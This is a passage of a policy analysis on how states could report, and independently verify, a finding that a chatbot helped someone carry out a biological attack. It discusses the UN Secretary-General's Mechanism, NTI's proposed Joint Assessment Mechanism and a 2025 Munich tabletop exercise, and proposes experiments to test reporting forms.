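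Under two-track reporting, State A must write every statement, although it may never see the best evidence. It could report truthfully and meet every deadline but still end up reporting "undetermined" because State B had not replied. In a BWC consultation, State A can at least put the question to State B, though State B has no deadline for answering.

The AI notification duty fits better because it binds whichever government has the evidence. Once the provider has told State B about the man's conversations, State B must report. But if the provider says nothing, State B's government has no evidence and therefore no duty, and the laws described earlier mostly require companies to report only after harm has occurred. Slow reporting at this stage can delay notification by months, as when the Australian government took 84 days to learn of the access to Medicare. A duty between states would therefore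 need a matching duty on providers in every state that hosts them.

Two-track reporting could borrow part of this. State A's opening notice could require each participating state that hosts a provider to say, within 30 days, whether it had asked its companies for relevant records and whether they held any. No treaty requires such a reply. State B could still withhold the records, but it would have to either admit they existed or falsely deny it in writing.

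Providers face a problem similar to South Africa's. The company that monitors its chatbot most carefully will find the most misuse and send the most reports, while a company that keeps no conversations will have nothing to report. If newspapers ranked companies by their number of reports, the most careful company would look the most dangerous. Governments can reduce this unfairness by keeping individual notices confidential and setting a minimum monitoring standard for all large providers.

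### Who could check the finding

Suppose State A reports that a chatbot probably helped the poisoner, and State B denies it. Other governments would want an independent investigation. The United Nations has one mechanism that might carry it out, and campaigners have proposed another.

The General Assembly set up the Secretary-General's Mechanism in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it in 1988. It already lets any UN member report a possible use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons and ask the Secretary-General to investigate. He can then send experts from a list that governments maintain. Unlike the investigation Russia sought in 2022, this needs no Security Council vote, so no state can veto it, but the experts need permission to enter a country.

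That permission can take months. Syria requested an investigation in March 2013, but the team did not reach Damascus until 18 August, after disagreement over which sites it could visit. Three days later a large attack took place in the suburbs. The team reported on 16 September that someone had used sarin there, but its mandate did not allow it to say who. Nobody has yet used the mechanism for an on-site investigation of a biological attack.

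State A can't trigger the mechanism on day 3, because that requires an allegation that a weapon was used. The mandate also refers to the 1925 Geneva Protocol and the customary law around it, which concern war more than the acts of one man in a rented unit. The experts would investigate whether a weapon had made people ill, which isn't the question State A needs answered. They could read the chats on the suspect's laptop if State A gave them a copy, but they have no power to demand the provider's records from State B. The list of experts was drawn up for work with patients, samples and laboratories, though governments could nominate AI specialists to it without changing the mandate.

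The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation in Washington, has proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism for serious outbreaks of uncertain origin. It would cover cases between those handled by WHO, which investigates outbreaks as health problems, and the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which starts from an allegation. State A could ask for help in the first week without accusing anyone, because the outbreak itself would be the trigger.

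This trigger suits State A much better, but the mechanism's purpose is still to establish whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. The team would need different skills to find out whether a chatbot helped. Because the mechanism does not exist yet, its founders could write AI records into its mandate. But if a government refused to supply what the team asked for, the team would face the same obstacle as WHO's advisory group.

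At best, either mechanism could confirm that an attack took place. That could make a finding about AI involvement more believable, but neither mechanism could check the finding itself without State B's cooperation.

On its own, State A could calculate a digital fingerprint of the chat log on day 75, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and send the code to other governments. Inspectors who arrived a year later could then confirm that nobody had edited the log since day 75. They would still need the provider's copy to know that the log was genuine when State A took the fingerprint.

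### NTI's exercise in Munich

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that NTI ran with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Fourteen senior figures from government, industry and research discussed a fictional pandemic in which an extremist group had used AI tools to engineer a virus. By the end of the scenario, the virus had killed about 60 million people.

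The participants agreed that existing security arrangements were not equipped for AI-enabled biological threats. They thought that both WHO and the BWC lacked the technical expertise to keep up, which counts against relying on either to judge an AI finding. They had little interest in creating entirely new regimes, but they did want an official international forum on the risks of AI in biology. Such a forum could receive the AI statements that currently have no designated recipient. But the participants imagined it studying threats and agreeing on danger levels in advance, not ruling on who had done what.

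Their preferred safeguard was managed access, in which the operators of powerful biological design tools check who users are before letting them in. It could also help investigators afterwards if the operators kept records of who had used which tool.

We can learn much less from the exercise about whether governments would report, because the script gave the players the AI finding. In the first stage, on 15 July 2026, scientists suspect that somebody engineered the virus. By the second stage, 28 days later, investigators have searched the group's compound and confirmed which kinds of AI tool it used. Nobody in the story withholds records or disputes the finding, and the commission of inquiry that forms a year later has the task of preventing the next attack. Severance and colleagues were not trying to test reporting forms, so these limits on what others can learn from the exercise are not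 faults in it.

### Experiments and dates that would help

A different kind of exercise could directly test how asking about AI affects reporting. The organisers would give national teams of health, police and intelligence officials the same unexplained outbreak scenario but different notification forms. Some would get the present form, some a form with an optional AI box, some a form with a compulsory one, and some the present form with a separate AI statement due later. Observers would record how long each team took to send its alert, how many people had to approve it, and which health facts it left out.

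Comparing two forms this way would take many more teams than a typical exercise has. As a rule of thumb, researchers need about 16 teams per form for an 80% chance of detecting a delay as large as the normal variation between teams. If teams using the same form typically differed by ten hours, 16 per form could reveal a ten-hour delay, but detecting a five-hour delay would take about 64 per form. Officials also know that reporting in a drill will not lead to border closures, so the organisers should tell some teams that trading partners have just punished a neighbouring country for reporting.

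Exercises can't show whether the later finding would arrive. To show that, governments would have to publish the dates on which, in real cases, they assessed the event, sent the alert, first asked a provider for records, received an answer, and reached each confidence level. They should include cases that are still open, because a list of only completed inquiries would make the delays look shorter than they are. Impouma and colleagues handled this problem by keeping 29 unfinished outbreaks in their analysis and marking them as such.

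Police forces could start with ordinary crimes in which a suspect used a chatbot, such as the bombings in Las Vegas and Palm Springs. Police follow much the same steps from an arrest to a provider's records as they would in a poisoning, and these ordinary crimes are common enough to give a usable average sooner.
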